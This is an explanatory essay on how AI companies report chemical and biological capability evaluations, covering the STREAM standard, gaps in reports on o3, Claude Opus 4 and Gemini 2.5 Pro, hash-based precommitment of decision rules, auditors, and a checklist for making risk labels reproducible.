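In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard with 28 requirements for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and non-profits. For each test, a company should state which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. It should also explain how the results led to its conclusion. If it used a rule such as "three of five", stating the rule is enough.

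The company should also state which results would have led to a different conclusion, and whether it registered those criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider. In one of the standard's invented examples, a company tells the British and American government testing bodies that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. Two of these are that the model improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points and that attackers get past its safeguards in at least 40 percent of attempts. An outsider with the five conditions and the results could work out the rating without asking the company.

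In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, though all three predate the standard. None of the three companies stated concretely what would have changed its conclusion.

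Two of the cases show how much a reader can miss. OpenAI gave its models virology questions with a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio later used a harder format, in which a model has to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35, an improvement the easier format had not shown. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

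OpenAI has improved on this with Astra. It used SecureBio's harder format and published a limit based on expert performance for each of the four High-level biology tests. The main gap is that it doesn't explain how those results combine. It also says only that further laboratory studies might change the rating, without specifying what findings would do so.

STREAM doesn't fully cover trials with novices or attempts by specialists to extract dangerous help, both of which OpenAI used as evidence for Astra's biology rating. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that a company can meet the standard with badly designed tests, because the standard covers only the quality of the reporting. An outsider who can reproduce a label knows that the company followed its rule, but not that the rule was good.

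Reed and colleagues suggest that companies that want a committee to decide could still publish, in advance, an indicative set of results that would point to a much higher risk than expected. The committee could depart from it but would have to explain why.

A company can also register a rule without revealing it. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) mentions publishing a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single word changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text. The company publishes the code before testing and the document afterwards, and anyone can check that the two match. The company should add random text to the document before calculating the code, because an outsider could otherwise calculate the codes of likely rules and look for a match. It also has to commit to one document per model, because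 otherwise it could register ten rules and later reveal whichever one gave the label it wanted.

Some details will always be too sensitive to publish. Under STREAM, a company can leave these out if it shows them to an independent body, which then confirms in the published report what it has seen. The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by the end of December 2026 could do this work and confirm that the rule existed before the results and that the company left out no unfavourable test. Readers would have to trust the auditors, which is difficult if the company can suppress what they write. SaferAI gave all twelve companies a score of zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

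### What an outsider needs to reproduce a label

A report that let an outsider get from the evidence to the label would contain:

1. The definition of the category, with the version of the framework it comes from.
2. Every test the company ran for the decision, including any it dropped, and the exact version of the model that took each one.
3. The score on each test, with the number of questions, the margin of error, the elicitation methods and the treatment of refusals.
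4. The limit for each test, where it came from and when the company set it.
5. The rule for combining the results, including how much weight specialists' opinions and laboratory trials received.
6. How much doubt the company accepts before it applies the label.
7. The results that would have led to a different label.
8. Any change since the last model, with the label that the old rule would have given.
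9. A description of what the company withheld, and the name of the independent body that checked it.

A company that relies on judgement will find the fifth item hardest to supply. It could write down how the committee weighed each piece of evidence and which piece decided the outcome. An outsider couldn't calculate the label from that record, but could check whether the committee treated similar evidence the same way for the next model.

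For Astra's biology rating, OpenAI has published the definition, the limits and much of the detail about scores. If it also explained in a few sentences how it combined the four results, and whether two would have been enough, readers would know which cell of the first table they are in. For self-improvement, it would also have to state the limits.
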